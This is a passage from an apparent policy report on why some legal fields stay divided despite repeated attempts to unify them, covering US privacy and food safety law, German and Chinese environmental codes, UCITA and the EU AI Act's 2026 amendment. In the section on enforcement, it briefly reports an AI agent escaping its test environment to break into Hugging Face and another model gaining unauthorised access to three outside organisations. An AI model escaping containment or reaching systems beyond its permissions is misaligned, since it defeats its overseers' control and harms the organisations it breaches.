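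The treaties suggest that drafters can copy procedures widely while the central definition stays in dispute. The construction cases only partly fit this pattern, because the courts agreed on the main rule as well. But many of their disagreements were also about who owes a duty to whom. Asking whether a builder owes a duty to a homeowner it has no contract with is much like asking whether a model's developer owes one to a hospital that bought the model from another firm.

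Sectoral AI laws could therefore come to share incident reporting forms, testing methods and record-keeping rules. The hospital and lending regulators can use the same form without agreeing on who must fill it in. Their definitions of "operator" are harder to align, because every change moves costs from one group to another. The hospital, the contractor and the worker on shift can each see which definition would make them responsible, and another ten years of cases won't make them more willing to accept it.

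## Why do some fields stay divided despite repeated attempts to unify them?

A sector-first plan relies on the legislature to unify the rules eventually, even if they have not converged on their own. The US Congress has had decades to unify privacy law and food safety law, with plenty of draft bills and expert advice, but both are still divided. Germany worked on an environmental code for about twenty years before giving up in 2009, whereas China adopted one in 2026. These four cases help explain who stops unification and why.

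### One diagnosis, six sets of records

The United States has no general privacy law for businesses. Congress has instead passed statutes for particular kinds of records, sometimes after a scandal. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records after a newspaper published a list of films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee.

Suppose that Ana has diabetes. Several organisations can learn this from their own records, and federal law treats each of them differently:

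| Who can tell that Ana has diabetes | Federal privacy statute | What it may do with the information | Can Ana sue under the statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her clinic | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), 1996 | Use it for treatment, billing and administration; most other disclosures need her written permission | No |
| A credit bureau that lists her unpaid clinic bill | Fair Credit Reporting Act, 1970 | Report the debt to lenders and others with a permitted purpose, generally without naming the clinic | Yes |
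| The bank that handles her payments to the clinic | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | Share it with many outside companies after giving notice, unless she opts out | No |
| A shop that rented her a film about living with diabetes | Video Privacy Protection Act, 1988 | Generally not reveal the title without her consent | Yes |
| A phone app in which she records her blood sugar | None of these | Mostly whatever its privacy policy allows | No |
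| The same app, if it is aimed at children and Ana is 11 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Collect it only with a parent's consent | No |

The app company has the most detailed record and, if Ana is an adult, the fewest legal duties. HIPAA would usually cover the app if her clinic had provided it, but Ana downloaded it herself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives its app's users. Deception is harder to show if the company discloses, even late in a long privacy policy, that it sells health data.

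Each statute may suit the records it covers reasonably well. Gaps appear when the same fact moves from one holder to another, and Ana is unlikely to know which statute then applies.

### Why the bills of 2022 and 2024 failed

In July 2022, a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have given people the right to see, correct and delete the data most companies held about them. It would also have limited companies to collecting what they needed to provide a product or service, so Ana's app would have had to justify what it kept.

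The full House never voted on the bill. Kerry (2026) explains in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* that Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker and a Californian, deferred to California's leaders, who objected that the bill would displace part of their state's privacy law. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell also withheld her support. According to the news report *Lawmakers unveil bipartisan comprehensive digital American Privacy Rights Act bill*, she objected to the hurdles facing individuals who wanted to sue, such as having to notify their state's attorney general and the FTC first.

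Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. The bill dropped the duty to notify officials before suing, but Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed letting individuals sue at all. Some Republicans also disliked a provision against discrimination in the use of data, and when McMorris Rodgers removed it, Democrats and civil rights groups withdrew their support. After reports that House Republican leaders would not take up the bill, it failed without a vote by the full committee.

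Provisions on pre-emption and private lawsuits are not especially hard to draft. Kerry, who has worked on privacy legislation since the Obama administration, calls them "endgame issues" because there are plenty of templates and the dispute is about which to choose. In 2020, he and his colleagues at Brookings proposed a bargain in which businesses would get one national standard in place of most state privacy laws, and consumers would get strong protections and some right to sue over substantial injuries. Both bills started out as versions of this bargain.

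ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes the business case for a single federal privacy law in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), arguing that differing state laws raise compliance costs and confuse everyone. It wants a federal statute that overrides state law completely and that only public officials can enforce, because it believes private lawsuits would invite baseless claims and discourage new products.

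Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued the opposite to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026). She said that public enforcers usually deal with systemic problems, so people whose requests a company ignores have no remedy unless they can sue. She also noted that eight federal privacy statutes, including those on credit reports, bank data and video rentals, let states provide stronger protection, and that no wave of state laws on these subjects had followed.

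Her example doesn't prove that a general federal law could safely leave states free to add to it. States have more reason to legislate about all personal data than about video rentals. But EPIC accepted pre-emption in 2022 and 2024 because it thought the federal rules were largely stronger than existing state laws. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, was willing to accept it if the federal protections at least matched Colorado's. Much of the opposition is therefore to a weaker national law, but a stronger one would lose the support of some businesses that want pre-emption.

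### State laws grew alike and made a national law harder

Five states had general privacy laws when the House committee voted in July 2022. By June 2026, 23 did, according to *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* (LaCasse). The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 24, probably because it includes a narrower Florida statute.

These laws are surprisingly similar. Kerry reports that every state except California has followed the structure and definitions of a Washington State bill that never passed. Virginia adopted the template in 2021, and other states copied it, much as treaty drafters copied the extradition clause. Supporters of a national law could argue from this similarity that the states have already done the hard part.

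Fitzgerald instead attributes the similarity to industry lobbying. She says that technology companies drafted the original model and that a lobbyist brought it to Virginia, whose law received an F on EPIC's scorecard. If she is right, the states received the same text rather than each learning the same lesson from experience, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

The remaining differences between state laws matter a lot to the people those laws protect. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data altogether, including Ana's blood sugar readings. Illinois has a law on biometric data such as fingerprints, and Washington has one on health data. Twelve states require companies to obey a browser setting that opts the user out of data sales and targeted advertising on every website they visit.

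Suppose Congress passed a national law that let companies sell health data with the user's consent and displaced all state privacy law. A user in Mississippi, which has no general privacy statute, would gain some protection. A user in Maryland would lose the state's ban on such sales and be asked for consent instead. Maryland's representatives could vote against the bill for that reason even if they strongly favoured a national privacy law.

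Kerry concludes that a bargain is harder to reach now than in 2022, because more legislators and state officials would have to accept weaker protection for their own constituents. States without a general privacy statute can object too. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that the consumer protection office in Hawaii, which has no such statute, opposed the latest federal bill because the bill would stop the state legislature from responding to new technologies.

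Rules can become more similar and still get harder to unify. Similar wording makes a national law easier to draft, but each new law also creates people who could be worse off under a national one. The same may happen with AI rules if states copy a common template and a few add stronger requirements.

### Privacy legislation in late 2026

House Republicans released the latest general privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. They wrote it without Democrats and based it on the common state model. It would override state laws that relate to its provisions and would not let individuals sue. Companies could collect only data relevant to the purposes they disclose. Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that this rule encourages companies to disclose as many purposes as possible, and called the bill worse than no federal privacy law.

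Even this general bill does not cover everything, and the House Financial Services Committee has its own bill to modernise the rules for banks. According to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026), the committee's bill would give customers stronger rights over their financial data in return for broad pre-emption of state financial privacy laws. Although the two committees coordinated their bills, Ana's bank and her app would still come under separate statutes if Congress passed both.

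Neither bill seems close to becoming law. In Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, a director of the privacy association IAPP in September called the chance of passing a general consumer privacy law by the end of the year "vanishingly small". He cited the midterm elections, the few working days left and competing priorities, including catastrophic AI risk.

Congress has kept working on narrower bills in the meantime. IAPP's tracker listed 49 federal privacy proposals by September, almost 40 per cent of them on children or education, according to Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026). Only two had become law, both in 2025. One covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, and the other restricts the sale of mortgage applicants' details. In June, leading House members from both parties agreed on a children's internet safety bill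 with privacy provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). On 3 December, Congresswoman April McClain Delaney introduced a bill on the federal government's own handling of personal data, which she announced in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

A narrow bill is easier to pass because everyone can see whom it helps, and it usually affects fewer state laws. It may also use up some of the public anger needed to pass a general law. Congress has legislated this way since the credit reporting statute of 1970.

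### One slice of bread or two

American food safety has been divided for longer. In 1906 Congress passed a meat inspection law and a general law on food and drugs on the same day. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) administered both at first, but the agency now called the FDA left the department in 1940. Today USDA inspects meat, poultry and processed egg products, and the FDA covers nearly everything else, which is almost 80 per cent of the food supply.

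Congress has moved the boundary between USDA and the FDA several times without removing it. Feedstuffs, a farming trade publication, recounts how daily inspection was extended from meat to poultry, and then to egg products in 1970. Eggs in their shells stayed with the FDA. In 2008 Congress gave catfish to USDA and left most other fish with the FDA.

Dividing food inspection between agencies can produce odd results. GAO's *Food Safety and Quality*, a 1992 report by Congress's auditors, found that USDA inspected packaged meat sandwiches with one slice of bread, while the FDA inspected those with two. GAO noted in 2017 that the same division of labour puts a frozen pizza under the FDA if it has only cheese and under USDA if it has meat.

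USDA visits a processing plant at least once per shift. A factory that makes sandwiches with one slice of bread, in two shifts a day, 250 days a year, would therefore get at least 2,500 visits over five years. If its sandwiches had two slices, it might get only one visit in that time, because the FDA must inspect a domestic plant at least once every three years if the risk is high, and otherwise once every five. An FDA inspection can take much longer than a routine USDA check, so the difference in scrutiny is smaller than 2,500 to one, but it is still hard to see how a second slice of bread could justify it.

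The agencies' staffing follows the same old boundary. GAO's *Food Safety* (2025) counts at least 30 federal food safety laws administered by 15 agencies, although USDA and the FDA do most of the work. USDA had about 6,500 inspection staff for roughly 7,100 establishments. The FDA had 432 investigators for about 75,000 food facilities in the United States and 125,000 abroad, or one investigator for every 463 facilities, although states also carry out some of its inspections. The FDA's target was 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but it averaged 917 a year between 2018 and 2023.

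### Decades of the same advice

GAO has criticised this arrangement for more than forty years. In its 1992 report, it called for inspections based on how risky a food is, and listed a single agency as one of three ways to reorganise them. GAO's *Food Safety* (1997) firmly recommended a single agency with uniform inspections based on risk. In *Federal Food Safety and Security System* (2004), Dyckman, a GAO director, again asked Congress for fundamental restructuring.

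In 2007 GAO put food safety on its list of high-risk government activities. GAO's *Revamping Oversight of Food Safety* (2009) called for uniform legislation and a study of alternative structures. By 2017 GAO's main proposal had narrowed to a national strategy for coordinating the existing agencies, and in January 2025 the White House budget office had no plans to write one.

Two members of Congress, Richard Durbin and Rosa DeLauro, also introduced bills to create a single food agency in 1999, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2015, according to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle. None became law.

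The agencies relied instead on agreements with one another. GAO found more than 25 of these in 1992 and at least 71 in 2005, in *Overseeing the U.S. Food Supply*. The agencies did not always carry them out. In 1992 GAO reported that inspectors often failed to notify the responsible agency of problems, and that agencies were sometimes slow to investigate the problems they were told about. Hospital and lending regulators could just as easily sign agreements about an AI model used in both sectors, but somebody would have to check that the regulators kept them.

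It is hard to say how much harm this has done, and GAO makes a stronger case that the division wastes inspections than that ending it would save lives. Six common pathogens cause about 10 million illnesses and more than 900 deaths a year in the United States, but a single agency would certainly not prevent them all. Daily inspection does not guarantee safe food either. USDA aimed to cut the share of poultry samples with the most harmful kinds of *Salmonella* by 4 per cent, but the share rose by 22 per cent that year. The industry groups, consumer groups and academics GAO consulted in 2005 disagreed about merging the agencies, although they all wanted more modern laws.

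Any forecast that Congress will eventually unify these rules has to allow for a long wait. Congress has not done so in the 29 years since GAO recommended a single agency, or in the 120 years since the two original statutes.

### A German code abandoned, a Chinese one adopted

Germany had separate statutes for air pollution, water, waste and nature conservation. In the 1990s, experts drafted a single code to combine them, and a version published in 1997 had 775 sections. The government shelved the project in 1999 because the federal parliament had only limited power over water and nature conservation. A constitutional reform in 2006 gave parliament broader power over both, and the environment ministry wrote a new draft.

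The main innovation was a single permit for projects that affect several parts of the environment. Suppose a dairy wants to build a plant that gives off fumes and discharges waste water. It has a right to a permit under air pollution law if it meets the conditions, but officials have discretion to refuse one under water law. A single permit requires lawmakers to choose between these approaches or combine them, so this was codification rather than consolidation.

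Bavaria objected that the new permit would add bureaucracy, particularly for farmers and small firms. Its governing party, the CSU, was also part of the federal coalition. On 1 February 2009 the federal environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, announced that the code had failed and blamed Bavaria. Parliament passed new statutes on water and nature conservation that summer, based largely on material prepared for the code. German environmental law improved in places but stayed in separate statutes.

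China's legislature began considering a draft Ecological and Environmental Code in April 2025. The National People's Congress adopted it in March 2026, and it took effect that August. The code has more than a thousand articles and replaces the general Environmental Protection Law and the main statutes on air, water, soil and noise pollution.

Chinese drafters describe their approach as "moderate" codification. They left the special laws on the Yangtze and Yellow Rivers in force outside the code, along with many natural resource laws, including those on forests and grasslands. The code deals with climate change mostly through general provisions. Part of the reason may be that some of the excluded subjects belong to other ministries, but the drafters could also reasonably have wanted to leave unsettled areas for later.

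Germany's last draft was moderate too, since the ministry planned to add waste law and other subjects later. Ambition therefore doesn't explain the different outcomes very well. A better explanation is that the Communist Party leadership supported China's code, and no coalition partner or regional government like Bavaria's could veto it. A democracy would not want to copy that. The code has also been in force for only a few months, so nobody can tell yet whether it has made China's environment cleaner.

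### Who has a reason to say no

Food safety best supports the idea that regulators and legislative committees defend their territory. The agriculture committees of Congress oversee USDA, and other committees oversee the FDA, so any merger takes responsibilities away from somebody. Even supporters of a merger disagree about which department should run the combined agency. President Obama proposed putting it in the health department in 2015, and the Trump administration proposed putting it in USDA in 2018. This evidence is circumstantial, because politicians seldom admit to protecting their territory. In the privacy case, the two House committees cooperated but kept the old boundary between their responsibilities.

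A general AI law would cross more boundaries than either. In the House alone, medical devices, banks and workplace machinery come under three different committees.

There is much less evidence that firms block unification to protect their past spending on compliance. Many American companies that have paid to comply with several state privacy laws still want a single national law. They face new costs whenever a state amends its law, and a national law would end that repeated expense. Because the SECURE Data Act follows the state model, firms could also reuse much of their earlier compliance work. Past spending may even give firms a reason to favour a general law if it resembles the rules they already follow.

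Firms sometimes resist changes to familiar rules. The 1992 GAO report found that USDA could legally vary meat inspections by risk but had not done so because industry and the public opposed it. German farmers and small firms worried about a new permit. In both cases, people may have been thinking more about future costs or safety than about money already spent.

Privacy is the clear example of people with strong local rules resisting a weaker general one. Food safety doesn't fit this pattern, because a state that runs its own meat inspections for local sales must already match the federal standard. In Germany, Bavaria instead resisted because it thought the general rule would be more burdensome. Privacy and the German case still share a similar bargaining problem. A single rule for places with different rules will usually be too weak for some or too demanding for others, and those who object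 need only one veto to block it.

Food safety also supports the claim that no crisis reaches every sector at once. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from Jack in the Box killed four children, and USDA responded with new rules on pathogens in meat and poultry. Outbreaks from spinach in 2006 and peanut products in 2008–09 helped persuade Congress to pass the Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in January 2011, which mainly strengthened the FDA. Each crisis improved the law for the foods that caused it, and then the pressure for reform eased. Privacy scandals such as the publication of Bork's video rentals had the same narrow effect.

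Britain could reform its workplace safety law without a crisis in every industry because unions and employers both asked for a general Act. In the American privacy debate, businesses and advocates both want a national law but disagree on what it should do to state laws. Most businesses want it to replace them, while most advocates want it to add to them.

AI might differ from food in that a fault in one widely used model could reach hospitals, banks and factories in the same week, whereas a contaminated batch of spinach does not make hamburgers dangerous. Such a fault would give every committee a reason to act at once, although each might still begin by writing its own bill.

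## What happens when the general law comes first?

American food safety law, the terrorism treaties and British factory law all began with rules for particular subjects. Lawmakers have sometimes done the opposite and written a general law while a technology was still new. The Uniform Law Commission wrote one for software contracts in 1999, but nearly every American state refused to enact it. The European Union passed one for AI in 2024 and amended it two years later, days before many of its main duties were due to apply.

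### A uniform act for software

In the 1980s and 1990s, American courts often applied the commercial code's article on sales to software. The article suited software poorly because it covers goods that the buyer comes to own, while a software customer usually gets only a licence to use a copy. The commission and the American Law Institute therefore began drafting Article 2B for licences of software, databases and online information.

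In 1998 the institute's members asked for a fundamental revision of the draft, and in April 1999 the two sponsors announced that the subject would stay out of the code. The commission continued alone and that July approved the text as a separate statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA).

A dentist who bought a program to manage her appointments might not see the licence until she installed it. Under UCITA, the licence would generally bind her if she clicked to accept it and could have returned the program for a refund. Its terms could stop her from passing the program on to whoever bought her practice, and could require her to bring any lawsuit in the vendor's home state. The 1999 text also let a vendor disable software remotely in a dispute, after giving notice, if the customer had agreed to a term allowing it.

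Consumer groups, librarians, engineers' associations and more than twenty state attorneys general opposed the act. So did insurers and other large companies that buy a lot of software. Virginia and Maryland enacted it in 2000, but no other state did. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed statutes against it, which lawyers called "bomb shelters". Under Iowa's statute, a dentist there could escape a clause in a Virginia vendor's contract that applied Virginia law. In 2002 the commission removed the right to disable software remotely, but this persuaded no more states to enact the act, and the commission stopped promoting it in 2003.

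UCITA may have failed because it favoured vendors or because it came too early. Some evidence supports bad timing, since the drafters had few court rulings on licences that customers saw only after paying, and the best-known one, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, dated from 1996. They also gave much thought to boxed software, which online subscriptions have since largely replaced.

But in the same month the commission approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which dealt with an equally new subject. Its main rule is that a contract or signature is not invalid merely because it is electronic. Nearly every state has enacted it, so newness alone can't explain UCITA's failure. Vendors and customers both gain from valid electronic signatures, but most of UCITA's disputed terms helped vendors and hurt their customers. The lenders of 1951 also won a law that favoured them, but few organised groups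 spoke for borrowers, whereas software companies' customers included insurers with their own lawyers.

The electronic signatures act doesn't show that writing a detailed law early is safe. It was easier to write early because it settles so little. A statute that divides rights between two groups requires much more knowledge of the trade, and in the 1990s the software vendors had most of that knowledge.

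### An AI law sorted by use

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law as it now stands, gives examples for each level of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It treats an AI system as high-risk in two situations:

- Its use is on a list that includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit.
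- It is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as some surgical robots.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are covered only by transparency rules, and most are not covered by any special rules.

A model with no particular use did not fit this scheme. The developer of a language model could truthfully say it had not designed the model to sort job applications. A firm that used the model to build a tool for sorting them would then have all the high-risk duties, but it might lack the information to carry them out, because only the developer knew how it had trained the model.

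The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to the problem. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving these models to codes of conduct, but the final text, published in July 2024, contains binding duties.

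If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, its general AI law would have had no chapter on the most important AI models. Three years of negotiation gave lawmakers time to notice the gap and add one. This supports waiting, but it gives only limited support to starting with sectors, because the lawmakers learned by watching what AI companies released and did not need ten years of experience from hospital or bank regulators.

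### Duties without standards

The Act's duties for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the Act leaves it to technical standards to turn this into testable requirements. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published one in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding duty.

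The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's text was final. The deadline was April 2025, which left the drafters about nine months to work from the law as adopted. According to the European Parliament, they missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025. The first standard, on how a provider should organise its quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others are still in development.

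A company can comply without a standard, but it has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, and the authorities may disagree. For some products, the delay in standards also rules out self-assessment, which is cheaper. EU product law often lets manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, they keep this option only if standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Otherwise they have to pay an outside body to do the assessment, and member states were late in setting up the system for approving such bodies.

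Sector regulators would have had to do much of the same work. Somebody has to decide how to measure the accuracy and robustness of a medical system whether the duty comes from a medical law or a general one. Sector regulators might have finished sooner in a field with good existing standards, but no sector offers a direct comparison. The firmer lesson is about scheduling, as the EU set a start date for the duties that did not depend on whether the standards existed.

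### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, and the change became law about eight months later. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July, so the adoption date of 29 May given by Parliament's research service must be wrong. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for the listed high-risk uses would have started.

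| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
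| Duties for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement affects some systems for much longer than the extra 12 or 16 months. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it indefinitely without meeting them, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Software changes often, so many such tools will probably lose this exemption within a few years. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

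### Machinery moves to its own law

The amendment also changed how the Act applies to machinery, by moving it from the first to the second of two lists of product laws in an annex. For products covered by the first list, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products covered by the second, such as aircraft, cars and trains, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to write corresponding requirements into the sector's own rules.

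Germany had demanded this. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives he would try to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". Parliament wanted to go much further and move all twelve product laws on the first list. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that the Council accepted only machinery. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's lead negotiator, called it "a major battle" and denied that the change was a concession to Germany alone, since companies in many countries had complained.

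For the eleven laws that stayed, the EU created a way to deal with overlaps one at a time. By August 2027, the Commission must identify cases where a product law already protects people at least as well as a particular requirement of the Act. It may then limit that requirement, provided the overall level of protection stays the same. Under the final text, the Commission does this through delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block within three months. Early reports had called these decisions "implementing acts".

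A hypothetical firm that makes a robot arm for stacking crates illustrates the effect of the machinery change. A camera system on the arm uses machine learning to recognise people and stops the arm when someone comes too close. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. In this example, machinery law requires an outside body to assess the system, which also makes it high-risk under the Act.

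| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI requirements are | AI Act, alongside machinery law | Machinery law, once the Commission adds them |
| When they start | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| What the manufacturer must do | Manage risks, check training data, keep logs, allow human oversight, monitor the arm after sale and report serious incidents | Meet machinery requirements that reflect those duties |
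| What the factory using the arm must do under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Assign trained people to oversee the system and tell workers about it | Nothing |
| Assessment | One procedure under machinery law, covering both sets of requirements | One procedure under machinery law |

The manufacturer gains an extra year and can look up its duties in one law. It has no fewer assessments to complete, because the original Act had already merged the two assessment procedures. Until machinery standards for AI exist, the manufacturer can rely on the AI Act's standards instead.

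The factory's position changes more than the manufacturer's. The European Union lists the parts of the Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law, and the list omits the article on users of high-risk systems. The factory still has duties under general workplace safety law, so the loss may be small in practice. But someone on the factory floor is most likely to notice that the camera keeps missing people in dark overalls, and the omitted article would have required the factory to have someone watching for this.

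The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. A second AI system that only plans shorter movements for the arm to save electricity would not count unless a fault in it could make the arm swing fast enough to hurt someone.

### Decodification or division of labour?

The machinery change looks like decodification. The EU took a subject out of its general AI law two years after enacting it and before the relevant duties applied. Other industries now have a precedent to cite, and Parliament has already supported eleven of them.

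Unlike the special statutes that broke up the European civil codes, the new machinery rules must follow the general law. The Commission must make them reflect the Act's requirements and give a "consistent" level of protection, and the Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk. The Act has also had a second list from the beginning, so the amendment extended an existing division of labour.

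In other respects the EU centralised enforcement further. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The amendment extended this to systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee AI in some fields that have their own supervisors, such as finance and policing.

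Agustín Reyna of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the amendment created "dangerous loopholes" and that future delegated acts could weaken the safeguards. This overstates what the text allows, because the amendment forbids a lower level of protection. But the Commission will have to judge whether two requirements protect people equally well while industry presses it to reduce paperwork.

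Industry groups complained that the amendment did too little. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, welcomed the machinery change but said medical device makers would "still face overlapping obligations". It said 95 per cent of these makers are start-ups or small and medium-sized firms. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told the IAPP that such "minor steps" would not fix the incoherence of EU digital law as a whole.

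It is unclear how much duplication there was to remove. One recital of the amending regulation says the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, while another cites possible overlaps as the reason machinery was moved. Both can be true if the two laws set different requirements but their paperwork overlaps. In that case, a shared form or a joint standard might have been enough, and the EU has also asked for joint standards.

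In aviation, the division of labour between the Act and sectoral law went wrong by accident. In 2024 the EU amended its aviation law so that the Commission would take the Act's requirements into account when writing rules for AI in aircraft. The drafters overlooked some relevant provisions, and in 2026 the EU had to add the instruction to seven more articles. Machinery rules can also become inconsistent with the Act if someone amends one and forgets the other.

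As written, the machinery change is closer to a sensible division of labour than to decodification. The Commission has until August 2028 to put the new requirements into machinery law. If it copies them fully and keeps them up to date, little will be lost except the duties on factories and a year's delay. The change will look more like the start of decodification if other industries win the same treatment on weaker terms.

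### The part that started on time

The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market on or after that date, while older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

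These duties also lacked harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It relied instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies and others. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late but before the duties began.

A company can follow the code or show in another way that it complies, much as a British employer can with an approved code under the 1974 Act. Signing does not give the company the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

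The duties on general-purpose AI models, which belong to no sector, were easier to put into effect than those that run through existing product laws. The model duties apply to far fewer companies and are enforced by one office, while the high-risk duties needed standards for many kinds of system and authorities in 27 countries. A legislature that wants a general law early could reasonably begin with general-purpose models, where it has the least existing law to fit around.

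These duties started on time, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission describes that year as one of "technical compliance dialogues", in which companies shared information and the office suggested improvements.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, commission model evaluations and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

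The summer's accidents made the need for these powers more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that providers should get "their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

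Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, it was asking providers of the most advanced models whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of. Having passed the general law first was an advantage here. The AI Office's power to demand answers took effect soon after the accidents, on a date the Act had already fixed, and nobody had to decide whether a break-in by an AI agent was a matter for the medical, banking or machinery regulator.

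Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of the Act's enforcement, but it is uncertain whether the Commission can do more than ask. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the accidents, though no court has decided the point. The Commission could reply that providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and that careless testing is one of those risks. Its position would be stronger if the model was already on sale.

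The AI Office is also small. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act. Accounts up to early December describe questions and warnings but no fines. Four months is too short to tell whether the duties have made any model safer.

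The dispute over testing has the same origin as the missing chapter on general-purpose models. The drafters of 2021 started from product-safety law, in which a product has an intended use and becomes dangerous to the public when a company sells it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and an AI agent can harm outsiders before its developer sells anything. The negotiators dealt with general-purpose models before the Act passed. If the lawyers are right about testing, the EU will have to amend the Act again.

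## Which risks of general-purpose AI models does sectoral law miss?

A country with only sectoral law has nothing like the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and each of its regulators can act only within its own authority. The FDA usually needs a product intended for medical use before it can act, a banking supervisor needs a licensed firm, and a labour regulator needs an employer.

By the time a general-purpose model reaches a regulated sector, its developer has already settled much of what it can do. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. A hospital, a bank and a factory each buy a product built on it, and all three products inherit the ability. Each sector's regulator can require the product in its field to work properly, but none can tell the developer to keep the model off the market or to guard it better while it is still in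 the laboratory.

British safety law before 1974 left out workers whose premises were not on any list, but Parliament could have covered them by adding their premises. Adding sectors doesn't close the gap for AI models, because training a model is not part of any sector that later uses it.

### A model's life under American law

The United States is a good test of sectoral law because it has many specialised agencies and no general federal AI law. In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI's legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined whether the government could use its existing powers to track and license the creation and release of frontier models. It concluded that the government could not, though several of those powers could do part of the job.

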